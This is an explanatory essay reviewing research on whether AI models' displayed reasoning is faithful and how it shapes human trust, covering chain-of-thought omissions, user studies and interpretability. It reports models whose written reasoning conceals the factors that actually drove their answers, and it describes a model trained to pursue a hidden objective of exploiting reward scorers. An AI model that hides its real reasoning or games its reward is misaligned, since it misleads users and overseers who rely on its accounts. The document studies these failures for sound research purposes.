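In most of these experiments, researchers decided what people would learn about a model. But a language model can describe its own process in ordinary sentences every time it answers a question. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering because this makes them better at difficult problems. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show users these steps or a summary of them.

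Suppose the loan officer's bank replaces its credit model with a language model. For each applicant, the model writes a paragraph about, say, a steady income and two missed payments before recommending approval or rejection. After reading a few dozen of these paragraphs, the officer will have a detailed theory of machine. She will believe that the model uses income and gives missed payments a lot of weight. But she has learned this from the model's explanations, so her theory will be wrong wherever they misdescribe how the model reached its recommendations.

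### What the account leaves out

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, whether or not that was a good reason. If a model rejects an applicant because of his postcode and its reasoning mentions the postcode, the explanation is faithful, however bad the reason. An explanation that mentions only his missed payments would be unfaithful, even if it were plausible and justified the rejection.

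A model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text, a fragment of a word at a time. The written steps become part of the input for the answer, so they can influence it. But the postcode is also in the input, and it can affect both the steps and the answer without being mentioned in the steps.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on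 average than reasoning that mentioned it.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another and, separately, whether the second was greater than the first. Some models tended to answer yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

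The two results for Claude are compatible because the experiments measured different things. The hint experiment measured how often the reasoning left out a known influence, while the paired questions measured how often a hidden influence was strong enough to make a model contradict itself. Both experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

For the loan officer, an omission rate like the one in the hint experiment means that she learns little when the reasoning doesn't mention a factor. Suppose the postcode affects 20% of the model's recommendations, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. If she reads an account that doesn't mention the postcode, the probability that it mattered is still

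(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 16%

If she assumes the account is complete, she will think the probability is zero. Reading more won't correct this belief, because most of the cases that would correct it look just like the others. She would learn more by changing the postcode on an application and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

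Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning covers only the information the model has. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how displayed reasoning affects people who know an important fact that the AI lacks. Their 752 participants played hiring managers, who saw candidates' scores from 1 to 5 and decided whether to hire them. The right answers came from a formula that gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5, and participants could learn the pattern from ten past decisions.

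Participants saw only education and experience for the first 20 candidates, then also saw personality fit for the next 20. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the personality score, and the researchers told participants this before the second 20. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but did not find out which ones were correct.

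Participants had good reason to overrule the AI in the second phase. Raising a candidate's personality score from 1 to 5 adds 6 points to the formula's total, while the same rise in education adds 4. The participants were in the same position as the officer in the false-belief example, who knows about a job loss that isn't in the file.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no reasoning, one paragraph of reasoning, or three paragraphs. Those who saw no reasoning instead saw a message that the AI was thinking.

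| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between phases (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning had a larger effect on agreement in the second phase, when people had more grounds to disagree. With the personality score, participants who saw no reasoning ended up disagreeing with the AI on 22.7% of candidates, compared with 18.7% for those who saw one paragraph of reasoning. Three paragraphs did not increase agreement significantly more than one.

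All three groups became more accurate when they received the personality score, but those who saw reasoning gained less. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The difference in gains probably overstates this effect, because the researchers also say that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was a good idea. For example, someone who goes from 62% to 78% gains less than someone who goes from 60% to 78%, but ends up just as accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasoning made people agree with the AI too readily than of how many mistakes this caused.

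The paragraphs were also condensed from the model's original reasoning, which was too long to read. The researchers used a prompt to turn that reasoning into three reasons supporting the final decision, written as though the model were still deciding. For the brief version, the prompt ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". These instructions would remove many of the doubts and false starts that might make a reader cautious. The original text might have been less persuasive, but users of commercial products often see condensed reasoning too.

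### Missing steps and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers examine a model's reasoning closely enough to protect themselves against visible flaws. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced an error into the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

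| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but overlooked most missing steps. This makes sense because readers can see a contradiction on the page but have to infer that a step is missing. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, missing steps were the most common error.

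Readers can find a missing step by thinking through the argument, but they can't tell from the text that a hidden influence, such as a postcode or a professor's opinion, affected the answer. If people overlook most missing steps, they are unlikely to suspect hidden influences.

Trust depended heavily on whether people noticed the error. Those who missed it gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for flawless reasoning, while those who spotted it gave 1.99. People who agreed with the model's judgment were also less likely to report an error. They may have read less critically because they liked the conclusion, or agreed because they saw nothing wrong.

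The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Some participants read reasoning full of words like "might" and "perhaps", and others read the same reasoning with words like "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the cautious versions and 40.5% of the confident ones, but agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that confident wording made people scrutinize the reasoning less. However, the two percentages appear to include reasoning without errors, since both are well below the average of about 58% for the three kinds of flawed reasoning. So confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it may also have prevented some false alarms. To know whether it made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, we would need to see its effects on flawed and flawless reasoning separately.

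Checking the reasoning is also difficult for other AI models. The six that Park and colleagues tested on the same task found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the flawless reasoning.

### Where reasoning has helped

Reasoning should be more useful when it points to something the reader can check. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. For part of each match, the humans on a team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving the team's final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

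When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one match, one AI teammate gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because they trusted its citation of the question more. They had the question, so they could check whether the clue supported the answer.

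Gor and colleagues did not randomly vary the explanations, though, so AI systems that cited clues may also have been better at answering, or may have cited clues mainly on easier questions. The researchers also used recordings of the matches to identify what teams discussed before revising an answer. Teams gave explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems and 35.0% for the players' own knowledge.

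The players also paid attention to some of the wrong features. Explanations that showed a good understanding of the question were more likely to accompany right answers, but players' choices were more closely related to whether an explanation contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Only citing evidence ranked highly both as a sign of a right answer and as a predictor of players' choices.

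Players learned which AI to believe. When their AI teammates disagreed, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time later. They had no information about the systems at the start, so they must have learned from playing with them. But they saw answers and results as well as explanations, so it is hard to credit the explanations alone for the improvement.

In a randomised experiment, doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning, though the reason is less clear. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes how 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. Others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a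 list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

The researchers think the reasoning helped doctors recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures do not support this well. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, while those who saw little explanation followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Doctors who saw the list of five possibilities were misled more often, following its top suggestion in at least 63% of the cases where it was wrong.

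Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it was right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. This difference could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning persisted when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the advice was correct. It was not significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this left fewer cases in which an explanation could make a difference.

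*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated advice from explanation more cleanly, because one model made the diagnosis and different methods explained it. The study tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors. The doctors were better at catching the AI's errors, and they did best without any explanation. According to Zewe, a language model's explanations raised their accuracy less than any other kind. Xu suggests that doctors already had a diagnosis in mind and checked the AI against their training, while laypeople used the explanation to form an opinion.

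That account also fits the quiz players, who knew their subject and answered before they saw the AI's suggestions. But answering first was not enough for the hiring managers, or for the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study. Answering first probably helps most when people know enough to find fault with the AI's reasoning. The laypeople who did worst without the AI, and so had the most to gain from good advice, also deferred to it most and were the least able to reject its bad advice.

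### What users believe about language models

Users already have beliefs about language models when they read a model's account of itself. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that several popular beliefs exaggerate something true. For example, models do learn by predicting the next fragment of text, but that doesn't make a finished product "just autocomplete", since it may also search the web or run calculations. Lin also rejects the ideas that models can produce only an average of the internet, that they merely copy their training data, and that safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core.

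The two remaining misconceptions each have two opposite versions. Some people think a model remembers everything about them, while others think it remembers nothing. Some think models reason like humans, while others think they understand nothing.

The mistake about memory could easily lead to bad decisions because it concerns the model's input. A patient who mentioned an allergy last month may assume that the model will take it into account today, but it can do so only if the product stored that conversation and put the relevant part into the model's current input. Otherwise, the model may give sensible-looking reasons for recommending a drug that she can't take. Lin cites studies in which users misunderstood what these systems store, but he is making an argument about common beliefs and does not estimate how many people hold them.

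A short video can change some of these beliefs. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and described how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions. The 470 participants, surveyed in November 2024, watched one video or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

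People who watched the companion video rated the models higher on cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering things (5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else), and on emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62). But their average trust in the models' output was 4.31, lower than the 4.77 among people who watched the tool video. So people can see a model as having more of a mind without thinking its answers are more reliable.

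In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation that contradicted itself or the answer. For instance, participants might read that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned.

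Overall, the videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers but only 62% of its inconsistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers, and accepted consistent answers about as often as everyone else.

Chen, Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. In their experiment, however, this vigilance could not have made people more accurate on average, because the researchers made Theta's inconsistent answers right exactly as often as its consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction probably is some evidence that an answer is wrong, so noticing it would help. Participants in the experiment were no more likely to reject Theta's wrong answers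 than its right ones. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How often users check

Conversations outside the laboratory suggest that users usually don't visibly question what a model tells them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 model answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of such conversations. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these pairs and carried on without doing so in the rest.

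The true rate of checking may be higher, because some users will have looked the answer up elsewhere without mentioning it. But many of the recorded checks were weak. Asking "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same model, and if its first explanation left out what influenced the answer, the second may too.

The answers often gave users little else to check. Using software, Biswas and Lin found references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. A review of a small sample suggested that a third of the references to authorities were false detections, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. Some products may also have shown links that the collections did not preserve. Even so, the answers probably claimed support far more often than they gave users an easy way to verify it.

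Displayed reasoning was not consistently associated with how users checked answers. In a collection of publicly shared conversations, it was more strongly associated with disputing an answer than with asking for support. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, it was more strongly associated with asking for support. The collections cover different products and users, so neither pattern shows how seeing the reasoning affects a given person.

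Checking was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%), possibly because a programmer quickly finds out when suggested code doesn't run, while someone who asks for a better paragraph may never find out that a claim in it is false.

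### Looking inside the model

Instead of relying on what a model writes about itself, interpretability researchers measure activity in different parts of its network and try to identify what that activity represents. If this gives them a more accurate theory of the machine, they should be able to predict the model's behaviour better than people who only talk to it.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. They gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

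The result suggests that conversation alone can leave experts with a seriously incomplete theory of a model. It is weaker evidence for the value of examining a model's internals, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so the difference could also reflect the teams' skill or luck. Discovering a model's objective should help people predict its outputs when the objective affects what the model does, but the two tasks are different.

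Looking inside a model does not necessarily help people predict its behavior, as the heatmaps of Vicki's attention showed. Experts with better tools may predict it more accurately, but they would have to demonstrate this on the same kind of test.

A fair test would randomly split experts into two groups and show both the same conversations with a model, but give only one group the tools to examine its internals. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new questions, which would need to include cases like the well-paid surgeon from a poor area. Suppose the bank's language model always writes about income but relies on postcodes. An expert who knew only its written reasoning would expect it to approve the surgeon, while one who had found the postcode's influence inside the network would expect a rejection.
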